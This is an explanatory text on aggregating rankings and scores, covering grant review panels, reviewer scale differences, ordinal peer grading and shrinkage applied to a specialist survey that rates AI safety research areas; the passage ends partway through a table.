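Kadekodi and colleagues regard the collapse as a deliberate warning but accept that it makes the method impractical for large, sparse data sets. They relaxed the rule when they combined people's labels of chatbot conversations as toxic or benign. With only two labels, most pairs of conversations were tied, so they counted only the raters who had labelled the two conversations differently and assumed the others deferred to them. This let the method order more pairs, but τ no longer limited the share of the whole panel that an order could overrule.

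## A grant panel that gives both scores and a short ranking

The rules described so far use only the order in which raters rank items. Grant reviewers usually give scores as well, which can show that two proposals are nearly equal while a third is far behind. But scores from different reviewers are comparable only if the reviewers use the scale in the same way. Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, analysed a panel that gave both scores and a short ranking, and built a model that combines them.

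### The panel and its funding line

The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) convened the panel in autumn 2020. Nine reviewers discussed 18 proposals and openly scored them from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst) in steps of 0.1 (41 possible scores). After the last discussion, they privately ranked their top six, without ties. Seven reviewers gave rankings, one of which listed only five proposals. Of the two who gave none, one had scored only a single proposal. AIBS attributed these gaps to things like child care during the pandemic, so Pearce and Erosheva treat them as unrelated to the quality of the proposals.

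Because the whole panel had discussed every proposal, the model places unranked proposals below ranked ones (the uncompared-last convention). A ranking of six proposals then orders 87 of the 153 pairs.

Reviewers' rankings didn't always match their own scores. Not counting pairs of proposals that a reviewer had scored equally, the seven reviewers ranked 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 22 pairs in the opposite order to their scores. Pearce and Erosheva call this inconsistency substantial, but five of the seven reviewers reversed at most 7 pairs out of 87.

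Pearce and Erosheva don't count tied averages, but *A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) lists the averages for a larger AIBS panel from the same year, with 12 reviewers and 28 proposals. Four pairs of proposals had tied averages, at places 2 and 3, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 20 and 21. A panel of that size usually has about three successful proposals, so none of the ties fell across the usual funding line. The tie for second place would have mattered if there had been money for only two. Third and fourth place were 0.07 points apart, less than the smallest difference a single reviewer could express.

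Ties are much more common within one reviewer's scores. In *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues (2023) studied 3,156 applications to a Canadian funding programme whose reviewers scored and then ranked a batch of applications. In the first phase, 84% of reviewers had at least one tie to break, and on average ties affected 32% of a reviewer's applications.

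### The Mallows–Binomial model

Pearce and Erosheva's model starts by giving each proposal a quality value p between 0 and 1. Lower is better, to match the AIBS scale.

The model generates the scores from these values. Subtracting 1 from a score and multiplying by 10 gives a whole number x from 0 to 40. The model treats x as a binomial count, like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A proposal with p = 0.4 gets 16 on average, or 2.6 on the original scale, and its scores typically vary by about 0.3 points either way. The binomial is used for convenience, not as a theory of how reviewers think. It implies that scores vary most in the middle of the scale, which was roughly true of this panel.

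The rankings come from the same values. Sorting the proposals by p gives the true order, and each reviewer's ranking follows a Mallows model around that order, in which every reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by e^(−θ). The larger θ is, the stronger the consensus. Multiplying the two parts gives the probability of everything one reviewer reports:

[e^(−θd) / Z] × the product, over all proposals, of C(40, x) pˣ (1 − p)^(40 − x)

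Here d is the number of pairs that the ranking reverses, Z is the Mallows model's constant, and C(40, x) is the number of ways to get x heads in 40 tosses. The fitting procedure searches for the values of p and θ that make the whole panel's scores and rankings most probable.

If the rankings support the order of the average scores, each p is the average score divided by 40. If the rankings and scores conflict, the estimates are a compromise between the two. Gallo and colleagues give an invented example with 16 reviewers, three proposals and a scale from 0 (best) to 4. Proposal 1 averages 0.81 and proposal 2 averages 0.44, largely because two reviewers gave proposal 1 a score of 3. But 14 of the 16 reviewers rank proposal 1 above proposal 2, including seven whose own scores had put proposal 2 ahead.

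The scores alone would give the two proposals quality values of 0.20 and 0.11. The joint model gives both 0.156, halfway between, with proposal 1 ahead by a negligible amount. The scores are only about a third as probable under these nearly equal values as under 0.20 and 0.11. But the rankings are tens of millions of times as probable if proposal 1 is better than if proposal 2 is, so the model puts proposal 1 first, while the scores keep the two values close.

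### What the joint model found

For the panel of nine, the joint consensus ranking puts proposal 7 first, proposal 14 second and proposal 17 last. The estimate of θ is 0.53, so each extra reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.59. At that value, a typical top-six list reverses about nine of its 87 pairs.

To measure uncertainty, Pearce and Erosheva used the bootstrap. They drew nine reviewers at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, fitted the model again, and did this 200 times. The intervals below cover the middle 90% of the results, converted here to the original scale:

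| Place | Proposal | Expected score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.61 | 1.41–1.80 |
| 2 | 14 | 1.68 | 1.60–1.74 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.09 | 1.96–2.22 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.60 | 2.30–2.81 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.66 | 2.23–3.10 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.85 | 2.50–3.16 |
| 7 | 18 | 2.94 | 2.78–3.16 |
| 8 | 13 | 3.09 | 2.92–3.26 |

Proposals 7 and 14 clearly belong in the top two places. Their order is uncertain, although five of the seven reviewers who gave rankings put 7 first. If AIBS could fund six proposals, Pearce and Erosheva would fund 7, 14, 1 and 6, then choose two from 10, 15 and 13, perhaps by lottery. They don't explain why they leave out proposal 18, which has a better expected score and a better interval than proposal 13.

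The joint order is close to the order from scores alone. One difference is that proposal 5 moves ahead of proposal 9. Proposal 5 had a slightly worse average score, but reviewers ranked it higher, and the model gives both the same quality value to three decimal places. Rankings alone did much worse. They couldn't separate proposals 2, 4, 9, 11 and 17, which nobody ranked, whereas the joint model gives proposal 4 an expected score of 3.3 and proposal 17 an expected score of 4.5.

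Adding the rankings changed the uncertainty more than the order. In the larger panel, proposal 17 came first in 99.7% of the resampled panels when Gallo and colleagues used scores alone, but in only 58% when they used the joint model. The table shows how often each proposal would get a grant under the joint model:

| Grants available | Proposal 17 | Proposal 19 | Proposal 25 | Proposal 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
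| 1 | 58% | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 83% | 59% | 58% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

Proposals 19 and 25 had the same average score, and reviewers split evenly on which was better. Gallo and colleagues suggest that the model may help to break this tie, since it ranks 19 above 25 more often than the reverse. But the tie would matter most if there were two grants, and then the two proposals would have almost the same chance of getting one. The panel seems to have had no preference between them.

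These percentages measure how much the result depends on who sat on the panel, not the probability that a proposal is the best. Pearce and Erosheva's follow-up note, *On the validity of bootstrap uncertainty estimates in the Mallows-Binomial model* (2022), shows that the intervals become accurate as the number of reviewers grows, at least for one quantity at a time. Nine reviewers is a small number for relying on that result.

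The model also assumes that scores and rankings are independent given the proposals' true qualities. In the larger panel, reviewers saw each proposal's average score before they ranked, so some may have copied the order of the averages. The model would then count the same opinions twice. Resampling whole reviewers allows for a link between one person's scores and ranking, but it can't correct for the influence of averages that the whole panel saw.

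### When reviewers use the scale differently

The Mallows–Binomial model has no term for a harsh or generous reviewer. This matters little when every reviewer scores every proposal, because a reviewer who is half a point harsher shifts every average by the same amount. But many funders and conferences send each proposal to only a few reviewers, and a proposal's average then depends on which reviewers it gets.

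Suppose that a generous reviewer scores proposals P and Q, and a harsh one scores Q and R, on a five-point scale where 5 is best:

| | P | Q | R | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous reviewer | 4 | 5 | – | Q, P |
| Harsh reviewer | – | 2 | 3 | R, Q |
| Average score | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | P, Q, R |
| Average after subtracting each reviewer's mean | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | R, Q, P |

Each reviewer's scores are consistent with the order R, Q, P, but the averages give P, Q, R. P comes first only because the harsh reviewer never saw it.

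The simplest remedy is to discard the scores and keep each reviewer's order. Here that gives R, Q, P, however the reviewers use the scale. This works because both reviewers judged Q. If the harsh reviewer had instead judged R and a fourth proposal, S, we couldn't compare P and Q with R and S from the orders alone.

The Canadian programme avoided this problem by converting each reviewer's ranks to percentiles and averaging them. Tamblyn and colleagues found that the ranks were more reliable than the scores. They measured reliability as the share of the variation between individual judgements that reflects differences between applications. Reliability was 0.59 for ranks and 0.54 for scores when reviewers judged the applicants, and 0.38 for ranks and 0.25 for scores when they judged the research plans of applicants who passed that stage. More experienced reviewers agreed more closely in their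 scores for applicants, but experience made no clear difference to the ranks.

The gain in agreement may have two causes. Reviewers started with the order of their scores and adjusted it, which gave them a second look. The conversion to percentiles would also have removed differences in harshness, even if they had changed nothing. Percentiles assume that every reviewer received an equally good batch, and they depend on batch size, so second place is the 80th percentile in a batch of 5 and the 92nd in a batch of 12. The study shows that reviewers agreed more when they ranked, but it cannot show whether they were more often right, because nobody knew the true quality of the applications.

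A second remedy keeps the scores but corrects for how each reviewer uses the scale. Subtracting each reviewer's mean restores the right order in the example, but it again assumes that the reviewers received equally good batches. If the first reviewer wasn't generous but drew better proposals, the correction removes a real difference. Using shared proposals avoids that assumption. Q got 5 from one reviewer and 2 from the other, so adding 3 to the harsh reviewer's scores puts them on the generous reviewer's scale. The correction then depends on just two scores for Q, and one odd judgement would distort it.

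Some corrections also adjust for how widely a reviewer spreads the scores. With two scores per reviewer, that turns every pair into −1 and +1, leaving only the ranking. Small batches are a problem in practice too. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

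Correcting for differences between reviewers helps only when those differences are large enough. In the peer review simulations in *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), adding reviewers' rankings to their scores gives more accurate results when reviewers are biased by different amounts, but plain averaging is the most accurate method when they are unbiased.

### Scores on completely unknown scales

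Wang and Shah prove that reviewers' scores can carry information beyond their rankings even when nothing is known about how the reviewers use the scale, contrary to what researchers have widely believed. They assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores. The scales can otherwise be arbitrary, even chosen by an opponent to be as unhelpful as possible.

In Wang and Shah's basic case, two reviewers each score one of two items, and chance decides who gets which. Neither reviewer compares the items, so a method based on rankings can only guess and will be right half the time. Always choosing the item with the higher score is no better in the worst case, because if one reviewer's scores always exceed the other's, this rule picks whichever item the generous reviewer received. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

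A rule that includes some randomness can do it. If the scores differ by g, choose the item with the higher score with probability

½ × [1 + g / (1 + g)]

and otherwise choose the other one. Suppose the generous reviewer would give the better item 5 and the worse one 4, while the harsh reviewer would give them 3 and 2:

| Who gets the better item | Scores (better, worse) | Gap | Chance of choosing correctly |
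|---|---|---|---|
| Generous reviewer | 5, 2 | 3 | 87.5% |
| Harsh reviewer | 3, 4 | 1 | 25% |

The average is 56%. The rule works because the gap is larger when the better item has the higher score, so the rule follows the scores more often when they are right. This holds for any pair of scales, because if the higher score is misleading under one assignment, it is correct under the other by a wider margin.

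Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items. Their method starts from an order that fits all the reviewers' comparisons, then uses the random rule on neighbouring items whose order those comparisons don't determine. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, their method is more likely to find the whole true order than any method that uses rankings alone.

The result matters more for theory than for grant panels. It shows that scores contain extra information even under the worst assumptions, but the guaranteed gain can be tiny. In one simulation with a biased reviewer, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. When both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, it made about 25% fewer, whereas trusting the higher score would have made none. The guarantee requires proposals to be assigned to reviewers at random, but funders usually match them to experts. A funder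 that knows roughly how its reviewers differ will probably do better with an ordinary correction for those differences.

### How many categories reviewers can use

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) once used the same 41-point scale as AIBS, but switched to nine points in 2009. One reason, according to NIH's *scoring system and procedure* (2009), was that even the most experienced reviewers find it difficult to make 41 reliable distinctions. Measurement experts had recommended 8 to 11 points.

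Visscher and Yengo (2023), in *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy*, calculated how much information a coarse scale loses. In their model, a reviewer's opinion of a proposal is its true quality plus random error, both normally distributed, and the reviewer reports the category that the opinion falls into. The correlation between the reported score and the underlying opinion is 0.80 with two categories, 0.96 with five, 0.98 with seven and 0.99 with ten.

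Their formula also shows how much finer scales help compared with extra reviewers. Suppose that a third of the variation in single reviewers' opinions reflects true quality, which is within the range that studies of grant review usually find:

| Reviewers per proposal | Categories | Correlation of average score with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 5 | No limit | 0.85 |
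| 10 | 5 | 0.90 |

Doubling the number of categories achieves almost nothing here, while doubling the number of reviewers makes a clear difference.

These correlations cover all proposals, but a funder with money for one in ten needs to separate the best ones, and reviewers may put nearly all of those in the same one or two categories. According to the NIH Center for Scientific Review, this happened on some panels after the change to nine points, with competitive applications often getting only 1s and 2s. For those applications the scale effectively has two points, and the model's losses are large with a two-point scale. The centre tested half-point steps in 2016, and an abstract for the Peer Review Congress describes another trial in which reviewers ranked the ten best applications after the meeting.

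Visscher and Yengo's model assumes that reviewers place their opinions in the right category however many there are, so it can't show whether finer scales confuse people. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, tested this with 3,434 Taiwanese school students who rated their interest in careers. Different groups used scales with 5 to 101 points or a continuous slider. For the least reliable of the six types of interest, reliability was 0.63 with five points, 0.73 with seven and 0.77 with nine. It stayed between 0.76 and 0.80 from 10 to 20 points, then reached 0.84 with the slider. The gains slowed at about seven or eight points, but the finest scales were still the most reliable.

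Part of that improvement may come from rating habits rather than better measurement. Someone who habitually marks the high end of a scale does so consistently, which can look like reliability. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, a study of job-satisfaction surveys, cites findings that such habits can account for up to a quarter of the variation in scores, and that they affect six-point scales more than four-point ones. On a grant panel, these habits make some reviewers harsher than others, which makes average scores misleading. The students were also reporting their own interests, which is easier than judging the merit of someone else's research.

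The evidence favours a scale with about seven to ten categories. A five-category scale loses little on average, and there is no good evidence that 41 categories do much harm, but finer steps are a poor substitute for more reviewers. If the difficulty is separating a few strong proposals, asking reviewers to compare them directly is more promising than adding decimal places. *Homophily in grant evaluations* describes how European Research Council panels already do this. They give each finalist an A or a B, then rank the A proposals because there is usually too little money to fund them all.

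## Students who each grade a few papers: how much order small subsets recover

Nobody can read every exam paper in an online course with 50,000 students, so ordinal peer grading divides the work among the students. Each student ranks a small bundle of other students' papers, and a rule combines these partial rankings into a ranking of the whole class. Organisers ask for rankings instead of marks because students have little experience of marking and could gain by giving everyone else low marks.

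*Aggregating Partial Rankings with Applications to Peer Grading* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2015) studies a design in which every student ranks k papers and every paper goes to exactly k students. Each ranking covers only a small fraction of the papers, but all papers are ranked equally often, and the organisers decide which papers each student reads.

### What small bundles can recover

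In a class of 10,000 with bundles of six, the students directly compare at most 150,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs of papers, or 0.3%. No rule can order all the remaining pairs with certainty. If two papers are neighbours in the true order and no student reads both, swapping them in that order changes nobody's ranking, so the rankings contain no evidence about which is better. Each student would have to rank at least 101 papers for every pair to share a bundle.

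Caragiannis and colleagues ask what share of pairs of papers the Borda rule puts in the right order when graders make no mistakes. Each student ranks a bundle of k papers. If no two papers share more than one bundle, the expected share of correctly ordered pairs is at least 1 − c/k for some constant c, written 1 − O(1/k). If pairs may share several bundles, the guarantee weakens to 1 − O(1/√k). Neither bound depends on class size, so students in a larger class need not rank more papers for the same guarantee to hold.

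Bundles of six papers illustrate the idea of the proof. Each paper has five companions in each of its six bundles, or 30 in all, and its score depends only on how many of them are worse. A paper better than 60% of the class beats 18 companions on average, and one better than 40% beats 12, so the first leads by an average of 6 points. With bundles of k papers, the average lead is about k(k − 1) times the share of the class that lies between the two papers.

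An unlucky draw of companions can erase this lead. To bound the effect of luck, Caragiannis and colleagues imagine revealing the companions one at a time. Each companion changes the expected lead only slightly, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how large the total change is likely to be. The typical total grows in proportion to k, while the average lead grows in proportion to k². Luck therefore matters mainly for papers separated by less than about 1/k of the class, and the share of pairs this close is also proportional to 1/k.

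The inequality is very loose. In the example above, it caps the chance of a wrong order at more than 90%, while the real chance is about 6%. The constant in the published theorem is about 49, so the guarantee is empty for bundles of fewer than 50 papers. The evidence for small bundles comes from simulations with about 1,000 students and no grading mistakes, in which guessing would get 50% of pairs right:

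| Papers per student | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3% |
| 3 | 83.0% |
| 4 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 92.0% |
| 8 | 94.2% |
| 12 | 96.3% |

### Which pairs go wrong

Most of the ordering mistakes are between papers of similar quality. If one paper is better than 51% of the class and another is better than 49%, the better paper leads by only 0.6 points on average with bundles of six, and the worse paper comes out ahead about 44% of the time.

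*How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, the follow-up by Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, gives figures for very large classes with bundles of six. When graders make no mistakes, the rule gets 92.0% of all pairs right, and 95.5% of pairs at least 5 percentage points apart. Closer pairs are about a tenth of the total, so they must account for roughly half of the errors. The rule gets 96.9% right among pairs that include a paper from the top tenth of the class, because such a paper beats nearly all the others in any bundle and most other papers are far below it.

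A student's score can depend significantly on which papers theirs is compared with. A median paper beats 15 of the 30 papers it is compared with on average, but more than a third of the time it beats at most 12 or at least 18. It then gets the expected score of a paper at least 10 percentage points lower or higher, even though no grader has misjudged it. Bundles of six also allow only 31 different scores, so in a class of 10,000, more than 300 papers share each score on average, and the rule breaks these ties at random. A certificate that puts a student in the top 10% is therefore much easier to defend than one that gives an exact place.

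### Graders who make mistakes

In the 2015 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated imperfect graders with Condorcet's model of errors, assuming that more accurate graders also write better papers. When students' accuracy in comparing two papers ranged evenly from 50% to 100%, Borda ordered 81.6% of pairs correctly with bundles of five and 88.3% with bundles of eight. With perfect graders, the figures would have been 90.4% and 94.2%. Larger bundles therefore help more when graders are unreliable, provided that students rank eight papers as carefully as five.

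They compared Borda with random serial dictatorship, which takes the students in random order and copies each student's pairwise orders unless they contradict what it has already copied. It also adds every order that follows from these, so if A beats B and B beats C, it puts A above C. It fills in the remaining pairs at random. With perfect graders and bundles of eight, this rule got 97.2% of pairs right, better than Borda, because it uses chains of comparisons. With the unreliable graders it got only 74.0%. If a careless student comes early in the order, the rule keeps that student's mistakes even when later students contradict them. Borda combines all the students' rankings, so mistakes can cancel.

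For the follow-up, Caragiannis and colleagues measured how well real students rank. On a computational complexity course at the University of Patras, 136 students in 2015 and 241 in 2016 each ranked six invented exam papers. The correct order was known because each better paper was at least as good as the worse ones on every question. Students put the best paper first 46% of the time in 2015 and 62% of the time in 2016, when they could prepare using the previous year's data.

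They then simulated exams with 10,000 students by drawing graders from these records. The table shows the share of pairs in the right order with bundles of six:

| Graders | Borda | Best rule of its class | Borda, papers at least 5 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 92.0% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Patras 2016 | 85.0% | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Patras 2015 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 82.4% |

When graders make mistakes, close pairs no longer account for most of the errors. With the 2016 graders, about 70% of the errors involve papers at least 5 percentage points apart.

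The third column covers every rule that orders papers by the full list of six ranks they received. Borda uses only the sum of those ranks. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that Borda is the best of these rules for perfect graders in a very large class, because the only useful evidence is then how many times a paper was ranked above another. With imperfect graders, the pattern of ranks can matter too. In two simulated populations, the best rule placed a paper with five first places and one last place above a paper with five first places and one second place. A second place probably means that the grader saw a better paper, whereas a single last place is more likely to be a grader's mistake.

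These refinements gained less than one percentage point with the Patras graders, while the 2016 graders did about five points better than the 2015 graders. Different people graded in each year, so preparation may not explain the whole difference, but training graders looks more promising than refining the rule. Real exams may also be harder to rank than the invented ones, since a grader often has to compare an exam with a better first answer to one with a better second answer.

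### Mistakes that graders share

The simulations assume that graders err independently. Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2016) give a reason to doubt this in *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation*. At a technology exhibition, 392 visitors each ranked six of 48 countries by population and six of 36 cities by cost of living. Borda ordered 80% of the country pairs and 82% of the city pairs correctly, compared with 86% to 93% in simulations with the same bundles and independent errors.

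Each country appeared in about 49 visitors' bundles, far more than the six readings per paper in the exam simulations, so independent errors should have mostly cancelled out. Visitors probably shared some misconceptions about which countries have large populations, though individual errors bigger than the simulations assumed could also explain part of the shortfall. Changing the points for each position hardly helped, as even the best set that Caragiannis and colleagues found put only 82% and 84% of pairs in the right order. Most mistakes were between countries with similar populations, and when the researchers weighted each pair by the difference in population, Borda's score for countries rose to 95%.

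*Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) studied a real university course, where the correct order of the students' work was not known. About 170 students reviewed 42 project posters and 44 final reports. Each poster received about 24 student reviews and each report about 13. The students gave marks out of ten, but the ordinal methods used only the order of each student's marks.

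Most methods ordered 20% to 30% of pairs differently from the final staff grades. Rankings based on a single teaching assistant's grade per project differed on 22% of pairs, but this comparison favours the assistants because the final grades drew on their reviews. The assistants disagreed with each other on about 34% of pairs for the reports and 48% for the posters. Student rankings therefore seem about as good as a teaching assistant's, but nobody can say how much of the 20% to 30% is the students' error and how much is the staff's. Raman and Joachims found no evidence that using only the order gave worse results than using the marks, and simply averaging the marks also did surprisingly well.

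They also estimated each student's reliability by giving each grader a separate error setting in the Mallows model. When they added ten fake graders who ranked at random, the Mallows methods placed all ten among the 20 least reliable graders for the posters, and 70% to 80% of the fake graders in that group for the reports. This is useful for catching students who don't try, but the estimates depend on agreement with other graders, so a careful student who avoids a mistake that most of the class makes would also get a low rating.

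### Why the assignment matters

The comparisons must link all the papers to determine a single ranking. Suppose three students rank papers A, B and C in that order, and three others rank D, E and F in that order. Twenty overall rankings agree with all six students: A, B, C, D, E, F; D, E, F, A, B, C; and 18 that interleave the two sets of papers. Having more students rank either set would not help. If one more student compared C with D and preferred C, only A, B, C, D, E, F would fit, but the order of the two sets would then depend on a single judgement.

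*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) notes that a ranking is not unique when two sets of items are never compared, even indirectly. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) combines comparisons with other measured characteristics, but it still assumes that the comparisons connect all the items.

How strongly the comparisons connect the items also matters. In a comparison graph, each item is a dot, and a line joins any two items that some rater compared. The graph's spectral gap is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces, and small if only a few lines join large parts of it. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) shows for the Plackett–Luce model that its bounds on the estimation error vary inversely with this gap. It also proves that assigning items to raters at random is close to the best possible design.

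A chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, is a poor design because errors accumulate along it. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) compares the chain with a star, in which every comparison includes the same central item. The chain's worst-case squared error is larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of items. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) finds a similar weakness in a barbell design, where few comparisons join two dense clusters. But the error grows with the number of items only for unfavourable sets of true strengths. When the strengths are random, it does not grow, though designs with larger gaps are still more accurate.

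The 2015 simulations of peer grading show how much the choice of design can cost. These figures are for perfect graders who each rank eight papers:

| Design | Borda | Random serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Random bundles | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| Separate groups of 57 papers, in which each pair shares one bundle | 94.1% | 72.8% |
| Separate groups of 8 papers, which the same 8 students all rank | 84.3% | 66.5% |

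In the last design, each paper is graded alongside only seven others, compared with up to 56 in the other designs. Eight perfect graders who read the same eight papers all produce the same ranking, so seven of the eight rankings add no information.

The middle row is more surprising, since Borda does as well with disconnected groups as with random bundles. This works because Caragiannis and colleagues assigned papers to groups at random, so a paper that beats most of its group of 57 probably beats most of the class. Random serial dictatorship does not benefit from the random grouping and orders papers from different groups arbitrarily. If organisers grouped students by ability, Borda would give the best papers in the weakest and strongest groups about the same score, and they could not detect the mistake from the rankings. Random bundles across the whole class avoid this risk and are just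 as accurate.

### Choosing a rule by splitting the raters

No single rule did best in all these tests, and a real class has no answer key with which to choose one. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes choosing the rule whose results change least when different people do the ranking. The method, aggregation by consistency, has three steps:

1. Divide the raters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately, and count the pairs of items on which its two rankings disagree, with half a point for a pair that either ranking ties.
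3. Repeat this for several random splits and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

When rankings are incomplete, most of an item's raters may be in the same group. The method gives such items less weight. An item with ten raters has a weight of 1 if they split five and five, 0.23 if they split seven and three, and 0 if all ten are in one group. A pair's weight is the product of its two items' weights.

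The main test used 100 simulated raters who each ranked 10 of 100 items, with every item ranked ten times. Because the true order was known, each rule's consistency could be compared with its accuracy. Rules that were more consistent across ten random splits also tended to be more accurate. The Kemeny rule was best on both measures for data from a Mallows model, and the Plackett–Luce maximum-likelihood estimate was best on both for data from a Plackett–Luce model. Choosing the most consistent rule would therefore have selected the most accurate one in both cases, even without knowledge of which model had produced the data.

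Astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA radio telescope in Chile evaluate each other's proposals in the same way. Each ranks ten other proposals, and two recent rounds had 1,635 and 1,729 proposals. Borda and the Plackett–Luce estimate were among the most consistent rules on these rankings. Kemeny did notably worse, but the search for its consensus stopped after 15 minutes per split, so the result may come from an unfinished search. Dropping each proposal's best and worst rank before applying Borda, a change that ALMA's staff had considered, made the results less consistent.

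A rule can be consistent and still wrong, because it can make the same mistake in both halves. For example, a rule that always lists the items alphabetically is perfectly consistent but useless. The method excludes this rule by admitting only rules that treat all items alike and all raters alike, but that isn't enough when some items are rated much more often than others. A rule that ties unrated films last meets this requirement, and two random halves of the MovieLens users would probably give nearly the same top ten, even though those would just be the most-rated films.

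The argument for consistency comes from statistics, where the estimate that varies least from sample to sample is the most accurate, provided all the estimates being compared are right on average. The 100 simulated raters made independent errors centred on the true order, which comes close to meeting that condition, so the test could not show what happens when it fails. If the exhibition visitors shared a belief that some country is larger than it is, both halves would rank it too high, and a rule that consistently reproduced the error would look better than one that sometimes avoided it.

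## Fifty-three specialists rate AI safety research: thin and self-chosen coverage

Surveys of specialists usually let raters choose which items to rate, because few people know a whole field, whereas in peer grading the organisers decide which papers each student reads. When raters choose, some items get many ratings and others hardly any, and the people who rate an item may be those who already think well of it.

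In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of technical research on making AI systems reliable and secure. They wanted to show funders where extra money would reduce the most risk, so they used the answers to rank the areas.

### From ratings to a ranking

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the 105 areas into 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors on papers that exemplified each area. About one in ten responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent picked one or more categories and rated the areas within them, skipping any they didn't know well.

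Specialists rated two statements per area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get what they call a promise score, out of 25.

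The respondents made 546 assessments, about ten each but only 5.2 per area on average. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. A funder reading down the list could easily mistake these areas' missing scores for low ones.

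These are the first six of the remaining 76 areas, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Place | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
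| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Multiplying the averages is a convention, but a fairly harmless one here, because scoring the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would leave the top eleven places unchanged.

The published list of the fifteen most promising areas has a small error. O'Brien and colleagues say that they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two of the fifteen average less than that on tractability: safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and understanding how language models reason (3.5). The second also appears in their separate list of important areas where progress is hard. Exactly fifteen areas in the full results meet the cut-off, including two that the list omits, which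 rank 16th and 19th. The list seems to be the fifteen areas with the highest scores.

### How little it takes to lose first place

The top-ranked area has three importance ratings, all of them 5. It has four tractability ratings, so at least one respondent rated its tractability but not its importance. If one such respondent had rated its importance a neutral 3, the average would have fallen to 4.5 and the score from 21.25 to 19.13, level with the area in fifth place.

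One more rating of 3 would have lowered the sixth-place area's score much less, from 18.59 to 18.25, because it already had 16 importance ratings. The area would still have dropped to eighth, because the scores around it are so close.

The same area shows how easily three raters can produce a perfect average. Its published mean and variance imply that the sixteen importance ratings were seven 5s, eight 4s and one 3. If only three of the sixteen people had responded, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that all three had given a 5. The area would then have had the same perfect importance score as the first-place area, without anyone changing their opinion.

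Small samples produce extreme averages in both directions, and the full results have this pattern. Of the eight areas with just three importance ratings, three rank in the top twelve and five in the bottom nine. The five areas with 14 or more importance ratings all rank between 6th and 25th. Real differences between areas may explain some of this, but chance would also produce this pattern.

### Shrinkage

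The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each item's average towards the overall average, and pulls hardest on items with few ratings. One simple version adds k imaginary ratings, or pseudo-ratings, to every item, all equal to the overall mean:

shrunk average = (n × item's average + k × overall average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of real ratings. With k = 5, an area with three ratings keeps 3/8 of its distance from the overall average, while an area with sixteen keeps 16/21.

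An extreme average from three people is probably part luck, and most areas are closer to the middle. The right k is the variance of individual ratings within an area divided by the variance of the areas' true averages. If ratings within an area have a variance of 1 and the true averages have a variance of 0.2, k should be 5. Shrinkage should be stronger when ratings are noisier and weaker when the real differences between areas are bigger.

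Across all the ratings in the full results, the mean is 3.86 for importance and 3.55 for tractability. For the area in first place, five pseudo-ratings give an importance of (3 × 5 + 5 × 3.86) / 8 = 4.29 and a tractability of (4 × 4.25 + 5 × 3.55) / 9 = 3.86. The score falls to 16.6. Doing the same for every area gives a new order:

| New place | Area | Importance ratings | Old place | Old score | New score |
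|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4 | 19.70 | 17.4 |
| 2 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 16 | 6 | 18.59 | 17.4 |
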